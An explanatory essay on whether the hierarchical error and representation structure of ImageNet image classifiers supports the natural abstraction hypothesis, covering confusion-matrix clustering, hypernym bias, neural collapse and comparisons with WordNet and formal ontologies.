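# What human-like class hierarchies in vision models show about shared concepts between humans and AI

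## Image classifiers, class hierarchies and the hope for shared concepts

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "beagle" or "tow truck". A classifier that mislabels a beagle usually labels it as another kind of dog, and hardly ever as a truck. When researchers group the classes by how often a classifier confuses them, the result often looks like a taxonomy that a person might have drawn, with dogs inside mammals, mammals inside animals, and vehicles on a separate branch.

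The resemblance bears on whether AI systems come to represent the world in concepts that people share. This is a question in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, AI systems come to share people's concepts mainly because of how the world is structured, and only secondarily because of how people build the systems. A program that sorts animals and vehicles roughly as people do, apparently without instruction, seems to support the hypothesis, though the support may be weaker than it looks.

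### How a classifier learns and where it errs

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values. The first layer of operations turns this grid into a new array of numbers, and each later layer transforms the array produced by the layer before it. In convolutional networks, which became the dominant kind for image classification after 2012, many of the layers consist of small filters that pass over the image and produce high values wherever a particular pattern occurs. The last layer gives one score for each class, and the program outputs the class with the highest score.

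The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and the full list of them for one photograph is that photograph's representation at that layer. If two photographs have nearly the same representation, the later layers receive nearly the same input, so the network will tend to classify them the same way.

Image classifiers are trained on photographs that people have labelled. For each photograph, a standard formula turns the network's scores into probabilities that sum to one. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability on the correct label. The training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over many passes through the photographs. The penalty doesn't depend on how the wrong labels relate to the right one. If the network puts 0.7 on "beagle" for a picture of a beagle, the penalty is about 0.36, whether the other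 0.3 is on "terrier" or "tow truck". Something other than this penalty must therefore explain why most of the network's mistakes are near misses.

To see the pattern, researchers run the trained classifier on photographs it did not train on and count the answers in a table, the confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier has only four classes, two dogs and two trucks, and gets 100 new photographs of each. With invented numbers, the table might look like this, with the true class at the left and the classifier's answer along the top:

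| | beagle | terrier | pickup truck | tow truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 85 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| terrier | 11 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| pickup truck | 1 | 0 | 87 | 12 |
| tow truck | 0 | 1 | 9 | 90 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 350 out of 400. Of the 50 errors, 45 mistake one kind of dog for another or one kind of truck for another. If the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong classes, only about 17 would stay within the dogs or within the trucks.

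To turn the table into a tree, we first add up the errors in both directions for each pair of classes. Beagle and terrier have 13 + 11 = 24, pickup and tow truck have 12 + 9 = 21, and no other pair has more than 2. We then join the pair with the most errors, followed by the next, until all the classes are in one tree. Here beagle and terrier join first, then the two trucks, and finally the two groups, which have 5 errors between them. The result is a small class hierarchy, a tree that gathers the classes into broader and broader groups. Each of the two upper groups is a superclass. A person names the superclasses "dog" and "truck" after seeing which classes ended up together, and the procedure itself doesn't use these names.

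A confusion matrix with a thousand classes is too large for anyone to find the groups by eye, but a computer can reorder its rows and columns until the errors form blocks. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) did this in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* and found that more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artifacts.

### ImageNet and WordNet

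The thousand classes nearly always come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words and phrases with the same meaning into sets called synsets, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine belong to separate synsets. WordNet links noun synsets by "is a kind of" relations, which lead from beagle to dog, from dog to mammal and from mammal to animal. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which describes the yearly competition that made the collection famous.

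The competition used a smaller list of 1,000 classes, and people today usually mean the 2012 version when they say ImageNet. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has one label.

Russakovsky and colleagues chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the WordNet tree. Since "beagle" is on the list, "dog" and "mammal" cannot be. A classifier that trains on these labels alone is therefore never given the broader categories as answers to learn. The classes are the leaves, or end points, of what Russakovsky and colleagues call a "trimmed" hierarchy. Researchers commonly describe them as leaves of the WordNet tree itself, which is nearly right, but a class may still have subcategories in the full ImageNet that the competition ignores.

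In practice, some classes on the list overlap. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that an Indian or an African elephant is also a "tusker", and that a "bathtub" is also a "tub". They also note that dog breeds make up more than 10% of the dataset, and ask whether this reflects human experience or mainly that of dog owners. Having so many breeds gives a classifier many chances to confuse one with another.

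Kisel and colleagues also provide real rows to compare with the invented ones. They ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on the ImageNet training photographs of three kinds of cat. Of the photographs labelled "tiger cat", the model classified 57.2% as tabbies, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. A tree built from that row would place the tiger cat beside the tabby, with the tiger close by, and would look sensible even though much of the confusion comes from the labels. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat and a tabby as one with a coat "mottled with black", and these definitions overlap. Many of the "tiger cat" photographs also show actual tigers, and Kisel and colleagues take the 23.8% as an estimate of how many. The row for the "tiger" class fits their reading, since the model classified 99.2% of those photographs correctly and none as tiger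 cats. If the model simply had trouble telling tigers from tiger cats, we would expect it to mistake at least some tigers for tiger cats.

The same problem occurs outside the animal classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and OpenCLIP assigned 44.6% of the laptops to "notebook". A confusion matrix therefore counts disagreements between a classifier and a set of labels. Errors by both the classifier and the labellers cause these disagreements, so both affect a tree built from the matrix.

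### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims. He calls the first abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, yet to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do one needs a single number, the angle to which the gear has turned. A box of bouncing balls works similarly. Chaotic motion soon wipes out any trace of where each ball started, and what remains useful is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. (In the formal version, a good summary is one that leaves distant parts of a system statistically independent of each other's details.)

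His second claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. His third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same summaries.

A taxonomy of animals would fit the hypothesis fairly well. Someone who learns that an unseen animal is a dog can predict a lot about it, such as that it barks and has four legs, without knowing anything about its individual cells. Learning only that it is a mammal supports fewer predictions, but those predictions apply to many more animals. If the hypothesis holds for cases like this, each level of the taxonomy is a useful summary, and a learner that had never heard of mammals might still form a similar category.

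Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a more mathematical one, ideally to be settled by proving theorems, with experiments to find out which ones to prove. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a type of experiment for each claim. The test of abstractability is to simulate something realistic in detail and measure how much information survives at a distance. The test of human-compatibility is to check whether a person would recognise what survives. The test of convergence is to train a system in a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, and look for those abstractions inside it. Comparing an ImageNet classifier with WordNet is none of these experiments. The experimenter has only the human taxonomy, with no independent account of which abstractions the photographs contain, and so cannot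 tell whether the classifier found the structure of the world or picked up a human habit of describing it.

Writers also differ on how much the name covers. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) use it for the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. They treat the mathematical description of those abstractions as a separate hypothesis, so the claim could be true even if the mathematics is wrong.

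Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because people's wishes are about things like trees, cars and other people, whereas a machine's internal state is a long list of numbers. Anyone who wants a system to protect people, or wants to check whether it is about to harm them, has to find whatever in those numbers corresponds to "person" (a problem known as ontology identification). If the hypothesis is true, there should be such a counterpart, with roughly the boundaries people expect. Wentworth thought that this would "dramatically simplify" alignment. If the hypothesis is false, a system might predict the world very well using categories that match no human ones, and an inspector would have nothing familiar to look for. Even if the hypothesis is true, a system can have the concept of a person and not use it when deciding what to do. Chan, Lang and Jenner criticise the research programme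 partly over its relevance to alignment.

### From a tree of classes to shared concepts

To get from the classifier's tree to the larger hope, an argument has to pass through five premises.

1. The classifier has a class hierarchy. The groups belong to the classifier, and are not a by-product of the method that drew the tree.
2. The hierarchy matches the human one.
3. People did not supply the match, whether through the labels, the choice of photographs or anything else that went into training.
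4. Other learners, including more capable ones, would reach the same groups.
5. Agreement on groups carries over to the concepts that a human overseer needs.

The conclusion is the shared-ontology claim: AI systems represent the world in concepts that correspond to human ones.

None of the five premises is trivial, not even the first, since the joining procedure above would return a tree even for a table of random errors. The third is awkward because WordNet supplied the list of classes and is also the obvious human taxonomy to compare the result with. On the fourth, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in a few studies more powerful models seemed to have more similar representations than weaker ones, as we would expect if the premise were true. But a team at the Swiss university EPFL re-examined a prominent version of that finding because they were unsure what the similarity scores meant,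 and EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes the picture they found as more complex. The fifth premise matters most for oversight. Two classifiers could produce exactly the four-class table above, one by using body shape and the other by using fur and paintwork, and they would disagree about a dog in a metallic coat.

The argument also needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). That is the most confidence this argument alone could give them in the shared-ontology claim. The claim may have other support, so a false premise would leave it unproven by this argument but no less likely than it was before anyone looked at a confusion matrix.

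The five-premise argument is a reconstruction from several sources, so no single author is responsible for it. Alsallakh and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of classifiers for the conclusion that visual object categories are naturally hierarchical, which is a claim only about the categories. In alignment research, a December 2021 review of the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis drew heavily on computer vision but did not use class hierarchies. It counted a finding about CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, as support for at least a weak form of the hypothesis. One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and also to the written word "spider". The review tried to explain away two findings against the hypothesis: classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, and adversarial examples, images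 with changes that a person barely notices, can make a classifier give a completely different answer.

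## What it means for a classifier to have a class hierarchy

According to the first premise, the groups in the tree belong to the classifier and don't come from the method that drew the tree. Whether this is true depends on what it means to "have" a hierarchy. Researchers have looked for hierarchies in four places:

- In the errors: the classifier confuses classes from the same group more often than classes from different groups.
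- In the distances between representations: photographs of beagles and terriers produce similar activations, and photographs of beagles and tow trucks produce very different ones.
- In the order of learning: during training, the classifier separates animals from vehicles before it separates one dog from another.
- In the decisions: the classifier uses the groups to reach its answer, for instance by detecting that something is a dog and then working out which dog.

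A classifier can have a hierarchy in its errors but not in its internal workings, or the reverse. Suppose a program has a thousand detectors, one for each class, that share no parts. The beagle detector will respond fairly strongly to terriers because they look like beagles. The program's errors will therefore form a neat tree, although nothing inside it corresponds to "dog". A program that never makes a mistake has no hierarchy in its errors, but it might still use "dog" every time it identifies a beagle.

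The hope that humans and AI share concepts depends mainly on distances and decisions, because these concern the model's internals. Errors and learning order are easier to study because a researcher can observe both in the model's answers.

### Errors in two blocks

The evidence about errors comes mainly from Alsallakh and colleagues, who ran publicly available convolutional networks on the ImageNet validation photographs. When they reordered the classes by similarity, more than 98% of the errors fell within two blocks, natural objects and artifacts. Most of the errors in each block fell within smaller blocks inside it.

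To judge the 98%, we need to know how many errors would stay inside the blocks by chance. Suppose that one block contains a share *p* of the classes, and that every wrong answer is a random class. A photograph comes from this block with probability *p*, and the wrong answer then falls in the same block with probability *p*. Adding the same product for the other block gives

p² + (1 − p)².

For two equal blocks this is 50%, and for blocks of 900 and 100 classes it is 82%. Blocks of 990 and 10 classes would reach 98% by chance alone. (The formula counts the correct class as a possible wrong answer. This hardly matters with a thousand classes, but in the four-class example above it would give 50% where the right value is a third.)

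The real blocks are much closer in size. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) counts 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, such as fungi and geological formations, among the thousand classes, so *p* = 0.522 and the chance value is 50%.

This baseline assumes someone chose the blocks before seeing the errors, but a similarity ordering uses the errors to choose them. Even in a random table, some classes happen to be confused with each other more than others, and a good ordering puts those classes together. The best ordering will therefore capture more than 50% of random errors.

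We can put a limit on the share of random errors that a search for a good ordering could capture. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, gave a wrong first answer for 42.6% of the validation photographs in the 2017 tests, or about 21,300 of 50,000. There are 2^999 ways to divide a thousand classes into two blocks, which is about e^692. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent events strays far from its expected value. It gives any one near-even division a probability below e^−834 of capturing more than 64% of 21,300 random errors. Even the best near-even division would almost certainly stay below 64%, so the search for a good ordering can't explain 98%.

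The calculation treats errors as independent, but real errors are not. Suppose a classifier confuses each class only with one randomly chosen partner, such as beagles with teapots and daisies with tow trucks. If we put 250 of these pairs in one block and 250 in the other, all the errors would fall inside the blocks, even though the classifier has no group larger than two classes. ImageNet does contain heavily confused pairs, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

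Groups fixed in advance give a better test. Malashin and colleagues took three groups from WordNet (artifacts, animals and others) and counted how often four trained networks chose a class from the right group. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, chose the right class for 79% of the photographs and the right group for 97.7%. It therefore got the class wrong for 21% of the photographs but the group wrong for only 2.3%, so 89% of its errors stayed within the right group. The share expected by chance is 44% (0.522² + 0.398² + 0.08²). For the other three networks, including a vision transformer, which is not convolutional, about 88% of errors stayed within the right group.

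This rules out random pairs, but not a classifier that confuses only close relatives. "Laptop" and "notebook" are both artifacts, so a classifier could confuse them without grouping artifacts together in general. To show that it has a broad group, we would need to see it confuse distant members of that group, such as dogs and birds. A fully trained network makes few of these errors, but a partly trained one makes many, which is one reason to look at the order of learning.

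The errors also depend on the test photographs. Alsallakh and colleagues converted the validation set to greyscale and ran GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet, on it. The network's scores fell by 60% for fruits and 67% for dishes, and it misclassified much of the food as tableware, cookware, containers or fungi. A tree built from these errors would place food much closer to tableware, even though the network's weights had not changed.

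### How the picture can suggest a hierarchy

Alsallakh and colleagues present much of their evidence through Blocks, an interactive program that draws the confusion matrix as a picture. Some of its settings make a hierarchy easier to see. If the classes already have a hierarchy, Blocks uses it to order the rows and columns, so ImageNet classes appear in WordNet order by default. The program leaves out the correct answers on the diagonal. The user can switch to a logarithmic colour scale, which makes a cell with one error much easier to see beside a cell with thirty. The user can also surround each non-empty cell with a halo, which turns one pixel into a three-by-three square whose outer pixels have 30% opacity. Alsallakh and colleagues warn that halos may shade empty cells.

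The logarithmic scale matters most for the question of pairs, because it makes a block of a few heavily confused pairs and some scattered single errors look more like a block with evenly spread errors. But both settings also make errors outside the blocks easier to see, and finding such outliers was one of the tool's purposes.

A person's judgement can also affect the tree. When a dataset has no ready-made hierarchy, or its hierarchy shows no blocks, the user runs a reordering algorithm, selects a block and runs an algorithm again inside it. At each step, the user adds only the sub-blocks that seem plausible to the hierarchy. Someone who finds a block of dogs and wolves will probably accept it, but may try a different algorithm if the block contains dogs and sofas. A tree built this way is therefore not independent evidence that classifiers group things as people do.

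The user also chooses how many blocks to outline. *Understanding the Error Structure as a Key to Regularize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2018) shows AlexNet's errors on the training photographs, arranged in WordNet order, and marks three blocks, for organisms, artifacts and food.

None of this explains the main result. Alsallakh and colleagues found the two blocks when they ordered the classes by similarity, without using WordNet, and got the same grouping when they ordered them by WordNet. The 98% is also a count, so it doesn't depend on colours or halos. The evidence for the finer branches is weaker. Malashin and colleagues drew confusion matrices for ResNet-50 in WordNet order and found breaks within the blocks. They conclude that WordNet only partially matches the pattern of errors.

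### A tree from random numbers

The joining procedure in the four-class example is a form of agglomerative clustering, and it builds a tree from any distances, whether they come from errors or from representations. Suppose that a random number generator produces these distances between four unrelated classes:

| | teapot | tow truck | daisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 62 | 35 | 81 |
| teapot | | 74 | 48 |
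| tow truck | | | 57 |

The smallest distance is 35, so the beagle and the tow truck merge first. We can define the distance between two groups as the average distance over all pairs with one member in each, a method called average linkage. The new group is then (62 + 74)/2 = 68 from the teapot and (81 + 57)/2 = 69 from the daisy. The teapot and the daisy are 48 apart, so they merge next. The two groups then merge at 68.5, the average of 62, 81, 74 and 57.

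The result is a tidy tree with two superclasses, and we can even name them. One contains things that move (the beagle and the tow truck), and the other contains things one might find on a garden table (the teapot and the daisy).

One way to catch such a tree is to check whether the distances have the form that a tree requires. In a tree, the distance between two classes is the height at which their branches join. If the beagle and the tow truck join first, the teapot must join both of them at the same height. So for any three classes, the two largest distances have to be equal. In symbols, every three classes *x*, *y* and *z* must satisfy

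d(x, z) ≤ max(d(x, y), d(y, z)).

The three-point, or ultrametric, condition requires that among the distances between any three classes, the two largest are equal. The random distances violate this condition for every choice of three classes. For the beagle, the tow truck and the teapot, the distances are 35, 62 and 74, so the two largest differ by 12. For the other three choices, the two largest differ by 17, 19 and 24.

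The two dogs and two trucks in the earlier example do far better. We can get a distance for each pair by subtracting its errors from 100. The dogs are then 76 apart, the trucks are 79 apart, and every dog is 98 or 99 from every truck. Among any three of these classes, the two largest distances differ by at most 1.

Real data never meet the condition exactly, but the cophenetic correlation measures how well a tree fits them. It is the ordinary correlation between the original distances and the heights at which the same pairs join in the tree. It is above 0.99 for the dogs and trucks. For the random numbers it is 0.86, which would look like a good fit to anyone who didn't know the distances were random.

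The random tree does so well because it is small, with three joining heights to match six distances. A tree of a thousand classes has 999 heights for 499,500 distances and would fit random distances much worse. The correlation therefore needs a baseline, which one can get by shuffling the distances many times, building a tree from each shuffled table, and counting how often a tree fits its shuffled table as well as the real tree fits the real one.

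The ultrametric condition also doesn't guarantee that the classes form groups. If all classes are equally far apart, the two largest distances among any three are always equal, so the condition holds perfectly.

### When distances become equal

Trained networks can come close to this situation. If a network is trained until it classifies nearly all its training photographs correctly, the last layer before the scores tends towards a state called neural collapse, in which all photographs of one class have almost the same representation and the class averages are equally far apart. In a full collapse, the beagle is as far from the terrier as from the tow truck, so the distances between classes contain no hierarchy.

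Malashin and colleagues used a sample of photographs from every class to measure the distances between classes inside ResNet-50 at each stage of training. They then correlated these distances with the number of steps between the classes in WordNet. (They call the result a cophenetic correlation, but it measures agreement with WordNet, not whether the distances form a tree.) The correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs (passes through the training photographs). It reached about 0.6 in the upper layers around the middle of training and then began to fall. Despite this fall, most of the finished network's errors were still between classes in the same WordNet group.

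Malashin and colleagues expected the classes to separate during training, but they didn't see this when they measured straight-line distances between representations. So they passed the representations through UMAP before measuring distances. UMAP is an algorithm that lays out points in fewer dimensions and adjusts for how densely they are packed. There are good reasons for this adjustment, but it means the curve describes UMAP's output rather than the raw activations.

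To study collapse, they trained a larger network, ResNet-152, for 350 epochs without the usual random alterations to the photographs. It classified nearly all its training photographs correctly, but only 65% of the validation photographs. When they plotted individual training photographs with UMAP, the relations between classes seemed to have disappeared. When they plotted the average of each class, the groups had faded but were still visible at the final epoch. The validation photographs showed no collapse. Whether this network's distances form a hierarchy therefore depends on whether we compare single photographs or class averages, and on whether we use training or validation photographs.

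Even when a network's classes look equally far apart, its representations can contain further structure. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after merging the classes in pairs to leave five labels. The representations appeared to collapse into five points, but the little variation that remained was enough to recover the original ten classes by clustering, without any further labels. A network can therefore keep distinctions that are absent from its training labels.

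### Broad groups come first

Alsallakh and colleagues also tracked how the confusion matrix changed as AlexNet trained. The untrained network gave random answers, so its errors were spread evenly over the matrix. The large blocks were visible after one epoch, and subgroups emerged in the second. By the end of training, most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups. This helps with the worry about close pairs, because errors that fill a large block after one epoch must include many between distant members of the group.

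Malashin and colleagues measured this effect, which they call hypernym bias. (A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "dog" is for "beagle".) They trained networks on the thousand classes as usual, then mapped each prediction to its superclass. For comparison, they also assigned the classes at random to superclasses of the same sizes. ResNet-50 took 6 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the three WordNet superclasses and 64 epochs on the three random ones.

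Artifacts and animals look so different that this contrast may seem unsurprising. Malashin and colleagues repeated the test with animals only, and the advantage shrank as the groups became narrower:

| Number of animal groups | Epochs with WordNet groups | Epochs with random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 |

The random groups are a good control because guessing is equally easy for both sets. Their accuracy follows almost entirely from the accuracy on single classes. A network that picks the right class with probability *P* gets a random superclass right with probability *P* + (1 − *P*)·*S*, where *S* is the 44% chance value given earlier. For ResNet-50 this formula predicts 88.2%, and the measured value was 87.6%. The slow curve for the random groups therefore just shows how fast the network learned individual classes, while the fast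 curve for the WordNet groups shows how early its mistakes began to fall within the correct group. Both curves are computed from the network's answers, so they describe the hierarchy in its errors over time but are little evidence of how it produces those answers.

Malashin and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because members of a group share features. A feature common to all dogs appears in training far more often than one found only in beagles, so the network learns to detect it sooner. They also tested whether the network recognises groups from coarse, blurry detail that it learns first. They found no support for this explanation, because blurring the photographs hurt recognition of the groups at least as much early in training as late. They found the same bias in a text classifier that sorts encyclopedia entries, and a weaker one on CIFAR-100, where each superclass has only five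 members.

The two teams disagree about where in the network the broad groups arise. Alsallakh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of one layer at a time and reported that early layers could separate the high-level groups nearly as well as the output layer. Malashin and colleagues never saw this in similar tests. In ResNet-18, their simple classifier chose the correct superclass out of three for 73% of the photographs using activations from the first stage of layers, and for almost 96% using those from the last stage. Always answering "artifact" would score 52%. The networks differ, so both results could be right, but Malashin and colleagues found the same pattern in three networks, including a transformer. It seems unsafe to say that classifiers in general recognise animals in their early layers and dogs in their later ones.

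### What the classifier uses to decide

An ordinary classifier computes scores for all thousand classes in one step, so it doesn't have to decide on "animal" before it considers "dog". It could still use such groups indirectly, by basing the score for "beagle" partly on features that all dogs share. To look for such features, Alsallakh and colleagues compared how individual neurons in GoogLeNet responded to different groups. For each neuron, they took the response that three quarters of a group's photographs exceed and divided it by the response that three quarters of all other photographs stay below. A value above 1 means that the neuron separates most of the group from most of the rest.

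No neuron in an early layer picked out wheeled vehicles, but some in a later layer did. Some of the neurons that responded to vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, because they had learned a pose that the two groups share in photographs. For other groups, such as fishes, the useful features included the background. No neuron responded much more strongly to "devices" than to everything else, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to how much devices vary.

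A superclass in the tree therefore need not have its own neuron. But the 2017 test checks one neuron at a time, so it would miss a concept like "device" if the network represented it through a combination of many neurons, none of which stands out alone.

Alsallakh and colleagues built a class hierarchy into the training of AlexNet by adding branches trained to sort the photographs into broad groups, with three groups at the first layer and more at each later one. They removed the branches after training, so the final network was no more complex than the original. Its top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct class is not among the network's top five predictions, fell from 19.6% to 13.02%. The share of wrong top predictions fell from 42.6% to 34.33%.

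It is hard to see why training AlexNet to recognise these groups should help so much if it had already organised its decisions by them. Alsallakh and colleagues explain in their 2018 abstract that the adapted network has to recognise a bear as a mammal too, so it relies less on backgrounds such as snow. If they are right, the standard AlexNet could identify some bears without relying much on features bears share with other mammals, even though its errors formed a hierarchy.

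However, the improvement may have another cause, because the branches also send error signals directly to the early layers, which can speed up training regardless of how the classes are grouped. Alsallakh and colleagues mention this benefit but credit the whole gain to the hierarchy. Their published comparison includes only the standard and adapted networks, and a third network with random groups would have helped separate the two causes. Malashin and colleagues found that group-level penalties contribute mainly early in training. They suggest that leading classifiers don't use WordNet because networks learn its relations anyway.

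The most direct test is to make a model classify by following the tree and see whether it does as well as before. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues did this in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026), using 13 models that, like CLIP, represent pictures and text in a shared space. Such a model normally assigns a photograph to the class whose representation is closest to the photograph's. The researchers clustered the class representations into a tree with two branches at every fork, and represented each group by the average of its two branches. They then classified each photograph by starting at the top and following the closer branch at every fork until they reached a class.

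They measure faithfulness, meaning how well the tree reproduces what the model does, as the accuracy of this descent divided by the accuracy of the direct comparison. Averaged over models and over ways of representing the classes, they found:

| Dataset | Classes | Direct accuracy | Accuracy by the tree | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.6% | 82% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 55% |
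| CUB (bird species) | 200 | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 67.5% | 18% | 26% |

Larger trees have more forks, so the descent has more chances to go wrong. The longest branch had about 6 forks on average for CIFAR-10 and 51 for ImageNet. If the descent lost 1% of its correct answers at every fork, it would keep about 94% of them after 6 forks, which matches the CIFAR-10 result, and about 60% after 51. On ImageNet it kept less than half of that 60%, even though most classes sit on shorter branches, so the individual forks must also be less reliable. Many of the wrong turns came high in the tree, and on ImageNet the descent followed only 39% of the correct path on average.

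A tree can fail this test even if similar classes lie close together. A photograph of an unusual dog may be closest to its own breed but closer to the average of some other group than to the average of all dogs. Comparing the photograph directly with each class then gives the right breed, but descending the tree leads to the wrong branch at an early fork. Low faithfulness shows that the model doesn't decide in the way the tree describes, but the classes may still form groups in some looser sense. High faithfulness is not conclusive either, because the measure compares only the accuracies of the two methods, which could be right about different photographs.

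These models learned from pictures with text, so the percentages may not hold for networks trained on ImageNet labels. The result also depends on how the classes are represented before clustering. On ImageNet, trees built from photographs kept 38% of the direct accuracy, while trees built from written descriptions kept less than 6%, even though the latter agreed slightly better with human taxonomies.

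## What it means for a classifier's hierarchy to match the human one

The second premise is that the classifier's hierarchy matches the human one, but people have produced several hierarchies, which disagree about ordinary things. A zoology book places the whale nearer to the dog than to the shark because whales are mammals, while someone sorting photographs by eye may well put it next to the shark. A classifier with either arrangement could match a human hierarchy, so we need to choose which human hierarchy to use for the comparison before we look at the classifier's.

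### Which human hierarchy

Researchers compare models with taxonomies of words, with formal ontologies, and with people's own judgements of how similar things are.

WordNet, the usual taxonomy of words, groups them by meaning, which can differ from how things look. Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, counted the ImageNet classes under WordNet's top categories. Traffic lights and street signs fall under "abstract entity", presumably because both are signals. Someone sorting the photographs would more likely put a traffic light beside a lamp post.

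WordNet also isn't strictly a tree. *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval* (Barz and Denzler, 2018) gives the example of a golf cart, which is both a vehicle and a piece of golf equipment. It is close to both cars and golf balls, although cars and golf balls are far from each other. A tree can't represent all three relationships, so turning WordNet into a tree requires cutting some of its links.

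A formal ontology is a set of concepts with logical rules that a computer can apply. If "cat" is under "animal", then every cat is an animal. Schwalbe and colleagues compared their trees with three large ontologies of general knowledge, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. Large ontologies can contain loops, in which A is a kind of B, B is a kind of C and C is a kind of A, so the researchers first removed a link from every loop they found. They then scored the trees that 13 vision-language models produced from CIFAR-10 photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same trees had an average agreement of 0.87 with OpenCyc, 0.80 with SUMO and 0.71 with Yago.

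Similarity judgements come directly from people, but they depend on what each person has in mind. *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) illustrates this with Georg Achen's painting of a woman at a castle window. One viewer might group it with other pictures of women, another with sunlit rooms, and a third with melancholic pictures. A researcher can narrow the question or average over many people, but either choice affects the resulting hierarchy.

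The references differ in cases that matter for classifiers. In their 2018 paper, Barz and Denzler describe a network that learned from images that pears are similar to bottles. A person asked about shape might agree, but WordNet classifies pears as fruit and bottles as containers.

In an example from outside vision, Kang and Lin (2021, *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*) built a tree from the errors of a program that guesses a speaker's native language from recordings of spoken English. The tree grouped Hindi with Telugu, which the researchers count in its favour because both are languages of India. Linguists would separate the two, because Hindi is an Indo-European language, like French and German, while Telugu belongs to the unrelated Dravidian family. The grouping therefore matches geography but not linguistic ancestry. A researcher who looks at the tree first can often find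 some human scheme that fits it.

### From a taxonomy to a number

Once we have a reference, we need a score, and we need to know what score a meaningless tree would get.

The most common approach compares two tables of similarities, one from the model and one from the taxonomy. For the model, we can average the activations over all photographs of each class and correlate these averages for every pair of classes. For the taxonomy, we need a formula that turns positions in a tree into similarities. Huang and colleagues used Wu and Palmer's formula:

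similarity = 2N / (N₁ + N₂).

Here N₁ and N₂ are the depths of the two classes below the top of the taxonomy, and N is the depth of their lowest common ancestor, the narrowest category that contains both.

Suppose the top category is "thing", with "animal" below it and "mammal" and "fish" below that. Whale is directly under mammal, shark is directly under fish, and beagle is under mammal with "dog", "hunting dog" and "hound" in between. Whale and shark are both at depth 3 and meet at "animal", at depth 1, so their similarity is 2/6 = 0.33. Whale and beagle are at depths 3 and 6 and meet at "mammal", at depth 2, so their similarity is 4/9 = 0.44. The whale is closer to the beagle than to the shark, as a zoologist would expect.

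Another common formula uses the number of steps between the two classes. Whale and shark are four steps apart (through mammal, animal and fish), while whale and beagle are five steps apart. This formula puts the whale closer to the shark only because the taxonomy has extra levels for dogs. The choice of formula can therefore reverse a comparison even when everyone agrees on the taxonomy.

The last step is to correlate the two tables. A rank correlation replaces each similarity with its rank, so it depends only on which pairs are more similar than others. If we shuffle the class names at random, the correlation is zero on average. But a value above zero is a weak result, because a model that only separated animals from artifacts would get one too. To test whether the finer groups match, we have to compute the correlation separately within animals and within artifacts.

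Schwalbe and colleagues used a score that works on the tree directly, which they call hierarchical consistency. For each group in the model's tree, they find the lowest common ancestor of its classes in the ontology. For each link from a group to one of its subgroups, they count the steps δ that lead down the ontology from the group's ancestor to the subgroup's. The link scores 0 if there is no such path, and otherwise

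min(1, 2/δ).

A link of one or two steps gets a full score, and a link of four steps gets half. The tree's score is the average over its links.

A tree can easily get a high score even when its groupings are wrong. In the earlier example, a tree could wrongly pair the beagle with the tow truck and the terrier with the pickup truck. If the ontology has "dog" and "truck" directly under "thing", the narrowest category that covers either pair is "thing". The links from the top of the tree to the two pairs therefore have zero steps, and the four links from the pairs to the single classes have two steps each. If a link of zero steps gets full marks, as seems natural, the tree gets a perfect score. Even if such links score nothing, the tree gets 4/6, or 0.67.

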